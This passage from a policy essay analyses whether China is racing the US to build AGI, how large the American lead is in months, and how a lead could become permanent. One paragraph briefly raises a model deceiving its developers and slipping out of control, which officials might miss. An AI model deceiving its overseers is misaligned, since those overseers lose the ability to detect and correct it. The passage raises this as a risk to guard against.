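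Public documents are weak evidence of intentions, since a government that planned to overthrow a nuclear power would have good reason to hide it. Leaders may also want more once they have more power. But US officials do not seem to be hiding a programme that already aims to overthrow China's government, because what they fund, sell and regulate fits their stated aims fairly well. Chinese leaders may conclude otherwise from the words "unquestioned and unchallenged", which leave no obvious place for China as an equal.

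### How quickly the government could take control

The first step also holds if the government takes over a company's AGI in time. The most likely legal route is the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defence, and control how they distribute essential materials, services and facilities. The government might use it to claim so much computing power that no company could train a frontier model outside the official project, though the companies would legally remain private. Hastings-Woodhouse says lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the support of Congress or the courts.

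Officials may already see the Act as a way of pressuring technology companies in general. According to a Washington Post report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*, Hegseth and his deputy considered using it in November 2026 to make Nvidia take back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. The Act does not let a president appoint a chief executive, but the government could have used it to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military work. The claim relies on three anonymous sources. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* notes that a Pentagon official denied the conversations had happened. It is unclear whether anyone threatened Nvidia.

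The government could also become a part-owner of AI companies. In June Trump told reporters that a partnership with the companies would be "a beautiful thing". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, treats this as openness to partial government ownership, which Senator Bernie Sanders also favours. The government bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A stake like that would bring money and some influence, but would not let the government direct a company's research.

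Courts could stop a president who acted unlawfully, though perhaps not soon enough. During the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks, and the owners got their mills back. An AI company might recover its offices in the same way, but by then the government could have copied its model, and a court would struggle to ensure that every copy was deleted.

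How long the government needs depends on what it wants. The June ban and the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies are precedents in AI for the first two rows below. The times in the last three rows are rough guesses.

| Government's aim | Likely method | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop outsiders from using a model | Export-control order | Hours |
| Use a model for its own purposes | Agreement with the company | Days or weeks |
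| Do so against the company's wishes | Defense Production Act or seizure | Weeks or months, with lawsuits |
| Direct the research on the next model | Large contracts, a new law or nationalisation | Many months |

A government takeover would be hard because the government needs the researchers as well as the computers. Some would resign rather than work on weapons, and many of the rest are foreigners who might not get security clearances. If the takeover slowed the research, the United States would lose part of the lead that had made the takeover worthwhile.

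The US government would also have to complete the takeover before China builds AGI. Suppose an American company builds AGI six months before any Chinese company. If officials take two months to understand what it has done and three more to gain control, the government has AGI for one month before China does. With a lead of four months, China catches up before the government gains control. A company might well ask the government for help, which would save most of this time. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without government assistance, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

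In the United States, therefore, companies are racing to build AGI, and the government encourages them, buys from them and occasionally restrains them, but it does not run a national AGI programme. The first step can still hold, because the government would probably control an American AGI in the end if progress were slow enough for officials to see it coming. It is least likely to hold if an intelligence explosion happens inside a company within a few months, which is also when even a short lead could be decisive.

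## Whether China is racing to build AGI

The Chinese government plans and funds its AI industry much more than the American government does. But as of late 2026 there was no public sign of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. Beijing's plans are mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, though several Chinese AI companies openly say that AGI is their goal. Specialists who read the same documents disagree about whether AGI is a minor interest of the Chinese state or a quiet priority.

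### AGI in Chinese state plans

The table lists China's main national plans for AI since 2017 and the meetings at which the Politburo, the Communist Party's group of about two dozen top leaders, discussed AI.

| Date | Plan or meeting | Main request | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | Lead the world in AI by 2030 | A research topic, on one translation |
| October 2018 | Politburo study session | Breakthroughs in basic theory and control of core technologies | Not mentioned |
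| April 2023 | Politburo meeting on the economy | Economic recovery | Officials should take AGI seriously and guard against risks |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Chinese chips and software, and an advantage in AI | Not mentioned |
| August 2025 | AI Plus initiative | Use of AI across the economy and government | Not mentioned |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Wide adoption, and progress in advanced technologies | "Explore development paths" |

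The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which makes the 2017 plan hard to interpret. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025), a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, translates one of the plan's research topics as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". He thinks the plan made AGI a goal from the start. A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points to an article that prefers the "general-purpose" translation. This translation seems more likely for 2017, because *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and Sheehan (2025), finds that Chinese leaders then thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition.

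Translation matters for Xi's words too. In Johnson's translation, Xi told the Politburo at the April 2025 session to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". This sounds much like the American idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but the Chinese phrase means roughly "get a head start and win an advantage" and has no word for "decisive". Elsewhere in the same article, Johnson translates it as "gaining the upper hand". Xi also asked for companies to lead the innovation, and states don't usually build weapons that way.

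The AI Plus initiative is the government's main plan for using AI. The State Council (2025) published the guideline on 26 August, setting targets for how widely people and organisations use AI agents and the newest smart devices. The targets are over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). By 2030 the "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth, according to a translation of the guideline by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A related plan for manufacturing, also translated by CSET, calls for three to five general-purpose models in wide industrial use.

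Johnson argues that AI Plus in effect made "applied AGI" a national goal, because the policy relies on agents and large general models. But China could meet the 90% target with AI no more capable than what it has now, if enough people used it. A government racing to build AGI would more likely set targets for what its best model could do.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is the best evidence that official interest in AGI has grown. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The plan encourages work on AI agents, robots and groups of cooperating machines, then calls for the country to "explore" ways of developing AGI. The mention takes up less than half a sentence of the 140-page document, according to the commenters who found it.

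The same plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). So Beijing cares about who has the best technology. But it wants to lead in many technologies at once, and the plan gives much less space to AGI than to the use of AI in ordinary industry.

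### Companies that want AGI

Chinese AI companies are far less cautious about the term AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's destination. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution writes in his newsletter, High Capacity, that many of China's leading AI executives talk openly and often about pursuing it. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also name AGI as their aim.

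These statements are some evidence of what the companies are trying to do, but executives everywhere have commercial reasons to talk about AGI, because it attracts researchers and investors. The statements are weaker evidence of what the state wants. Johnson takes Wu's remark as a sign that the Party-state now considers AGI attainable and necessary. The same remark from an American chief executive would not be a statement of US policy, although Alibaba has more reason than an American company to keep its public statements acceptable to its government.

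Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Most American laboratories expect to reach it by training language models with more and more compute. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts this, as does Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Both think that an AGI must learn by acting in the physical world, for instance through a robot. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a test of this approach in Wuhan, with plans to extend it nationwide.

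If Zhu and Yao are right, an American analyst who looks only for enormous data centres could miss a Chinese AGI effort. But the method would probably be slow, because robots have to be built and can gather experience only as fast as the physical world allows. A government that expects the race to be over in two or three years seems unlikely to choose it.

### Chinese and American spending

Private investors put about $12 billion into Chinese AI companies in 2025 and about $286 billion into American ones. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Four American companies spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple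 AI races*.

Chinese government spending makes up part of the difference. Bank of America forecast that China would invest up to $98 billion in AI in 2025, including up to $56 billion from the government. That $56 billion would be about 0.3% of Chinese economic output, not far below the Manhattan Project's peak share of American output, and about four times what the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomous systems.

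So the Chinese government may already be spending enough for a national AGI programme, if the forecast was about right. But nobody directs the money towards AGI. General Groves controlled nearly all of the Manhattan Project's budget, whereas China's ministries, provinces and cities spread the money over data centres, chip factories and subsidies for local companies, and often compete with each other. Singer and Sheehan report that China created an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and that the 2017 plan steered this existing system towards AI.

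State banks also lend to the AI industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's plan to put 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) into the industry, but the bank is spreading that over five years and across the whole supply chain, from chips to robots.

### The race as an American story

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, makes the best-known case against the idea that China is racing to build AGI. He concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that the race to AGI is among American companies.

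They point out that Beijing has not made a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. Most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and think today's methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it. The government's long-term goal is to move the economy away from cheap exports, and its 2024 plan for economic reform led to a law that promised private companies stronger rights. Chan (2026) reached a similar conclusion in his April testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, where he said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and that AGI is not their goal.

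Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues also trace how the story spread in the United States. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, retells a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every policy it wanted, including looser copyright rules.

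This is a good reason to be sceptical of American companies when they describe China's intentions. But a profitable claim can still be true, so the companies' motives don't settle whether China is racing. The evidence from Chinese policy is much stronger, though some of it is getting old. When Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, the Five-Year Plan had not yet mentioned AGI and Claude Mythos did not exist.

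Beijing's behaviour further supports their argument. According to AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon asked a panel in Washington why the American lead had not already caused a crisis if Xi believed what American laboratories say about AI. A leader who expected to lose his nuclear deterrent within a few years would probably do more than encourage factories to buy software. The most likely explanation is that Xi doesn't believe the laboratories, or thinks he has much more time than they think. But he might believe them and be preparing in secret.

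China's chip policy also suggests that Beijing expects a long contest. When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell better chips to China, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) describes official pressure on Chinese laboratories to use domestic hardware. A government that expected the contest to last decades might well accept slower progress now in order to stop depending on America, whereas one that thought it would end in 2028 would want every good chip it could get.

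### The case that Beijing is racing quietly

Johnson makes the strongest opposing case. He argues that Beijing wants both AGI and wide adoption of AI, so it is a mistake to ask which one it wants, and that each helps the other. Adoption brings in revenue and public support, which sustain research. Research gives the Party AI that no foreign government can cut off.

He points to a series of local and scientific projects. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the city of Beijing backed Zhu's institute in 2020, and in 2023 the city published measures to pool compute and explore "new paths" to AGI. Anhui province drew up a three-year plan for general AI, with subsidies worth millions of dollars for some projects. In 2024 the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a centre for AGI software, and in 2025 Shanghai invited proposals on several branches of AGI.

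Several of these projects look much more ordinary when examined closely. Chan writes in High Capacity that the Beijing measures seem to use "AGI" and "AI" almost interchangeably, and that they offer the usual support for compute, data and applications. A provincial contest for general AI may simply be a contest for useful software. Johnson shows that Chinese officials have put a great deal of effort into large, general models, but not that the central government has told anyone to build a system that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, or set a deadline for doing so.

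The military evidence is also mostly about using AI. Janes reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls "intelligentised" warfare, which involves AI, autonomous systems and networked information. Reuters found in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year had named DeepSeek's models. These purchases show that the PLA takes AI seriously, but they are more like the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI than the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb at Los Alamos.

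The government's control over researchers is more suggestive of a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for security reasons. Governments restrict people's travel in this way when they consider their knowledge strategically valuable. But officials would have reason to do this whether they feared losing the secret of AGI or only losing good engineers to a competitor.

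Writing for CNAS, Stokes considers four interpretations of what is happening in China and describes the country's approach as a messy, still-developing mix of all four. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is "not the North Star" for Chinese AI that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be.

This mixed verdict is the most convincing, because different people in China want different things from AI. Liang can be trying to build AGI while a planning official wants more productive factories and a general wants better drones. They can all use the same models and data centres. China is therefore not racing in the sense that Aschenbrenner fears, but it would already have models and data centres to build on if its leaders decided to race.

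### How Beijing could take over a company's AGI

Beijing could end up controlling the first AGI without having planned to, if a Chinese company built it for its own reasons and the Party then took charge.

The Party has overruled large technology companies many times. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. They later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. State bodies also took seats on some companies' boards. A Chinese executive who received an order like the one Anthropic got in June 2026 would be very unlikely to sue.

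In July 2026 four writers at ChinaTalk estimated what would happen when a Chinese laboratory first matched Claude Mythos. They considered three outcomes:

- The company releases the model with little interference.
- Ministries and then trusted companies get it first, and the public gets a restricted version later.
- The state keeps the full model for itself and the company becomes a national champion.

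Their estimates for the last outcome were 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. Three of the writers also gave figures that imply a 55% to 80% chance of the state getting first access through one of the last two outcomes. These are informal guesses by people who follow Chinese AI closely, and Mythos is not an AGI. The figures should probably be higher for a real AGI, since the state would have more reason to step in.

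The writer who gave 15% thought Xi had learned from the 2020–2022 crackdown that the state cannot produce breakthroughs by itself. If so, a state takeover of AI labs could slow work on the next model, as it could in the United States, though Chinese researchers would find it harder to resign in protest.

### The Party's fear of AI it cannot control

The Party has its own reason to be careful with AI, because an AI it could not control might threaten its rule. Its earliest AI regulations dealt with what citizens see. Officials worried that personalized recommendations would keep people from seeing the Party's chosen stories, so from 2022 companies had to register the algorithms that recommend news and videos and use them to spread "positive energy". Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023.

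Singer and Sheehan find a cycle in this regulation. Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel strong in technology and loosen it for the sake of growth when they feel weak. ChatGPT made them feel weak. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed that developers guarantee that all their training data and everything their models produced was true and accurate, which no company could have done. Scholars and companies objected, and the version regulators issued in July was much softer.

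This cycle is a reason to doubt that Chinese caution will slow the race. The Party relaxed its rules when it thought it was behind. If it believed that the United States was about to build superintelligence, it would probably relax them again, when mistakes would be most dangerous.

However, an AI that acts against the Party is a much bigger threat to it than a chatbot that says forbidden things, and leaders may be less willing to compromise on that threat. The political scientist Victor Shih, who studies the Chinese elite, made this argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The Party distrusts any power it does not control, so Shih expects it to place trusted people in agencies and companies to watch for an AI slipping out of control. On this view, the Party's obsession with its own survival could make it more careful than a democracy that leaves AI to private companies.

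But Party oversight would help only if officials recognised danger and reported it. An official inside a laboratory might not recognise a model that was deceiving its developers. If he did, he might hesitate to tell his superiors that a national success was dangerous. China's leaders can stop a project with one order, but the same political system can keep bad news from reaching them. Officials in Wuhan, for example, punished doctors who warned about a new virus at the end of 2019.

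Chinese officials began to speak more seriously about AI after Claude Mythos appeared in the spring of 2026. In June, according to ChinaTalk, Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at China's main planning agency, spoke of strengthening prevention and working with other countries on AI oversight. In July, Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Later that month, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain "under human control" and called for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies.

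Practice had not yet caught up. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, that same month, apparently without close official scrutiny. One of the ChinaTalk writers wrote that the government did not seem to check new models for hacking or biology skills. China's safety standards discuss loss of human control, and the country has set up a national AI safety association, but it still enforces its rules on political content most strictly.

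Chinese officials' fear of hacking or unrest probably slows the release of AI more than the research. They can delay a public launch while the laboratory continues training a better model and the security services use the existing one. Chinese courts have ruled that a company cannot dismiss workers just because AI can do their jobs, which also slows adoption and the revenue it brings. Neither the delays nor the rulings prevent a determined state from continuing research in secret.

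Fear could even lead China to speed up its research. The Party would worry about relying on foreign AI that it cannot inspect, and far more about an American superintelligence aimed at it. The Party may also see AI as a way to detect disloyalty among its officials. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing now, but warn that American belief in a race could push it into one. Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise fears that the story of a race will become self-fulfilling.

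### Signs of a crash programme

Beijing's requests are fairly well known because the plans, speeches and company statements are public. The claim that it has no secret AGI programme is an inference, based mostly on the absence of things a large one would need. China has hidden big projects before. It kept its nuclear weapons programme highly classified in its early years, and in the 1960s Mao had industrial cities built in remote regions to protect them from attack. ChinaTalk notes that a model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory, since nobody outside China has a reliable estimate of how much compute it has or who is using it.

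But secrecy would limit the programme's size. If it took a tenth of the $56 billion that the government may have spent in 2025, it would have $5.6 billion a year. That is nearly three times what Zhipu has raised in total, but only 1.4% of what the four big American companies spent on capital projects that year. Such a programme could probably copy and adapt other people's models. To overtake the American laboratories, it would need a much cheaper method than theirs or far more compute, which would be harder to hide.

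| Sign of a crash programme | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The state gathers the country's best chips in one project | Transformer finds no concerted move to centralise compute |
| A national plan sets a date or a performance target for AGI | The Five-Year Plan only asks the country to "explore" |
| Beijing takes every advanced chip it can buy | It steers laboratories towards Chinese chips |
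| Leading companies stop publishing their best models | Regulators discussed limits on foreign access, but Kimi K3 came out openly |
| Top researchers move to closed sites | Officials discourage travel to the United States |

No single sign would prove that China is racing to build AGI. Moonshot might stop publishing its models just to make money from them, for example, and regulators might restrict exports because they fear hackers. But if several of the signs appeared within a few months, they would be much harder to explain any other way.

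The disappearance of researchers may be the hardest sign to conceal. Few people in China can lead work on a frontier model, and most of them know each other and have colleagues abroad. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

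## How large the American lead is and whether a lead lasts

The second step of an overthrow requires a lead that lasts long enough to use. For most of 2026, the best American models were about four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. By December the gap was probably growing, because American companies had made their models harder to copy and Chinese companies were losing access to chips abroad. Half a year is a short time to build an arsenal. A lead of that length could still be decisive if AI made research dozens of times faster, but there is little sign of that so far.

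### Measuring the gap in months

Researchers measure a lead in months by finding how long ago the leader's best model was only as good as the follower's best model is now. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score. For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch found when the best American model had last scored about the same as that day's best Chinese model or worse. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 because no Chinese model beat GPT-4 until May 2024.

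The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, uses a method from school examinations. It estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, assuming that the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier in the spring. CAISI scored models and tasks on the same scale, so that a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. The scores imply that DeepSeek would have only about a 24% chance of solving a task that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an 80% chance of solving.

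DeepSeek's own tests had put the model only about two months behind. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained for. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. On a published test of advanced school mathematics, they scored 100% and 97%. CAISI isn't neutral, since it describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI, but its explanation for the difference is convincing.

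In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a new Chinese model performed as well as an American one released six months earlier. In hacking skills, it matched an American model released four months earlier. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months.

| Source | Period or date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average |
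| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the American model it matched overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | The same, for cyber skills only | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |

Other measures make the gap look tiny. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. But a percentage difference in scores doesn't measure how far behind a follower is in time. When both models score near the maximum on a test, the follower can get 97% of the leader's score and still fail most of the hard tasks that separate them.

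Impressions of which country leads can change quickly, as they did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one general index that month but had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

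Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking, which is more relevant to overthrowing a government than web design is. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

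The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the gap also fluctuates because companies release models only every few months. If a Chinese model is five months behind on the day it appears, and no better Chinese model comes out for six months, China is 11 months behind just before the next release. Headlines about a new Chinese model usually appear when the gap is smallest.

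The newest figures suggest that China has fallen further behind. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Some of the difference comes from recent changes to the index's method that hurt Chinese models. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could reach nine months.

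### Open-weight models and Chinese models

Many reports of China's progress are really about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Between January and late May 2026, the best of these were four to seven months behind the best closed models, depending on how the lag is defined. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months if an open model catches up once it is statistically hard to tell apart from an older closed one, and six months if it has to score higher. The average difference was eight points on the index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

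The open-weight lag and the national lag have been similar because the best American models are closed and nearly all the best Chinese ones are open. But the open-weight lag could change while the national lag stayed the same. It would shrink if an American company released the weights of an excellent model, and grow if Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best ones. Alibaba has already kept the weights of its large Qwen 4 model private.

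The lead that matters for an overthrow is the gap between the best systems the two governments could use, including those that nobody outside a company has seen. American companies do not always release their strongest models. Anthropic, for instance, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Epoch AI says its figures may be too low for this reason and because open models tend to do worse on private tests. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so nobody can measure the real gap from public data.

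### How Chinese companies stay close

A follower can learn from the leader's mistakes without repeating them. Much of the basic science is public, including the 2017 Google paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Leading American companies now publish less about their methods, but they still sell access to their models, and competitors can learn a good deal from the models' answers.

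Developers use distillation to exploit this on a large scale. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The FBI and two other American security agencies made a similar accusation that month. Anthropic competes with these companies, and Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its design. But distillation probably does help Chinese companies. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation.

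The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is bad at hacking. American companies try to stop their public models from helping with cyberattacks, so a developer who trains on those models' answers gets few good examples of hacking.

Distillation works only while the leader lets outsiders use its best model. If a government kept an AGI for itself, a rival could no longer distill it and would have to invent the missing parts or steal the model's weights. This is a reason to expect a longer lead once somebody builds AGI.

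Chinese companies also get American chips that the export controls were meant to deny them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can more easily rent the chips in another country, which requires no smuggling.

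In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted overseas data centres from renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some data centres that already do this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Moonshot is especially exposed because it prefers to rent computing power abroad. It has released a major model about every six months, but The Business Times reports that the company expects the next one to take a year or more if it loses all overseas access. In the earlier example, a model that was five months behind at its release would be 17 months behind after a year without a successor. Other Chinese companies would probably release something in the meantime, and DeepSeek is already adapting its models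 to Huawei's chips. But if most of them had the same problem, the American lead could grow to more than a year without any American breakthrough.

Kyle Chan told VOA that the limits on distillation and on renting computing power affect different stages of training. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, when a developer improves a finished base model at particular tasks. Computing power matters most for pretraining, which builds that base model. So better safeguards against distillation should slow small updates first, and the new rule on renting should delay the next generation of models.

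### Huawei's share of Nvidia's output

The biggest American advantage is in compute. Anthropic cites estimates by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire compared the two companies' product plans and likely output in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). Huawei's production can rise even as this percentage falls, because Nvidia's is growing faster.

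Both sources have a stake in the argument. McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, which expanded the export controls, and he wrote the article to defend them. Anthropic wants tighter controls on companies that compete with it. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell to China, and its executives have long stressed Huawei's strength.

Chip specifications support a large gap. At low precision, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 35 to 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei would need 18 to 25 chips to match one Rubin, even before accounting for its slower memory. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese chip industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

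But it would be wrong to conclude that the United States has 25 or 50 times as much compute as China. McGuire compared one company's yearly production with another's. China has other chipmakers, a large stock of Nvidia chips from earlier years, and whatever it rents or smuggles. Estimates of national compute are much closer together:

- Anthropic cites a study which estimates that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.
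- Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. They covered only a small part of the world's AI supercomputers, and China may have hidden some of its own.

The large American advantage in compute has so far produced a fairly small lead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, although its GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Copying and better methods evidently made up for most of the difference in compute.

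China's other strengths are unlikely to close the rest of the gap. Qian examines China's supply of researchers, electricity and data in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that power is little use for AI without advanced chips and memory. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian also reports that American officials and experts who want a bigger lead could not tell her how big it would have to be.

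### The H200 chips that China did not want

The gap in compute depends on Beijing's choices as well as Washington's. After Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, CNAS analysts warned that this threatened a key American advantage (*Sharper*, 2026). The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but at 8-bit precision it does about twice as many operations a second as the Ascend 950DT. Large sales could have narrowed the gap considerably.

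American critics of H200 sales to China had worried about what China would do with the chips. Nvidia ended up shipping few of them because Beijing steered companies towards domestic chips instead, apparently out of concern for Huawei.

The American lead is less secure than it looks, since part of it exists because China chose not to buy American chips. If Chinese leaders became convinced that AGI was close, they could tell companies to order every chip available. But the US government would probably be more frightened by then too, and might stop the sales. Even if it did not, the companies would need months to receive the chips, install them and train a model, so the orders would help China only if they were placed well before the first AGI was built.

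### When an early lead becomes permanent

A lead in AI might fade, as most technological leads do, or it might keep growing. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, uses a model to find which conditions lead to each result. The model has two competing economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. Some versions also track a gap in capital.

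Each of these gaps can widen the others. Better AI is worth using in more places, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more data centres. Meanwhile, the follower narrows the gaps by copying the leader's technology and building up its own industry. Whether the lead lasts depends on which effect is stronger.

A much simpler version with only two gaps shows how this works. Let T be the gap in technology and D the gap in use:

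- Change in T per year = bD − aT
- Change in D per year = cT − dD

Here a and d are the rates at which the gaps close by themselves, b is how much wider use improves the technology, and c is how much better technology encourages use. The lead keeps growing if b × c is greater than a × d, and fades if it is smaller. Suppose a is 0.3, d is 0.2 and c is 0.3. If b is also 0.3, b × c (0.09) is greater than a × d (0.06), and the gaps eventually grow by about 5% a year. If b is only 0.1, they eventually shrink by about 7% a year. A modest change in how much a country learns from using its AI can therefore determine whether its lead grows or fades.

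Sytsma ran thousands of simulations because nobody knows the real values of the model's inputs. In many, the two economies converged, and in many others a small early lead grew into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce dominance, but learning from use or reinvesting profits could also produce it. The leader in such a case might be the country that spread AI fastest, which would not have to be the United States.

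The follower also has a much better chance if it intervenes early, while the gap is small, than if it tries to stop a leader who is already far ahead. Early intervention can often delay or prevent a lead that comes from reinvestment or wide use, but an intelligence explosion is hard to stop once it has begun.

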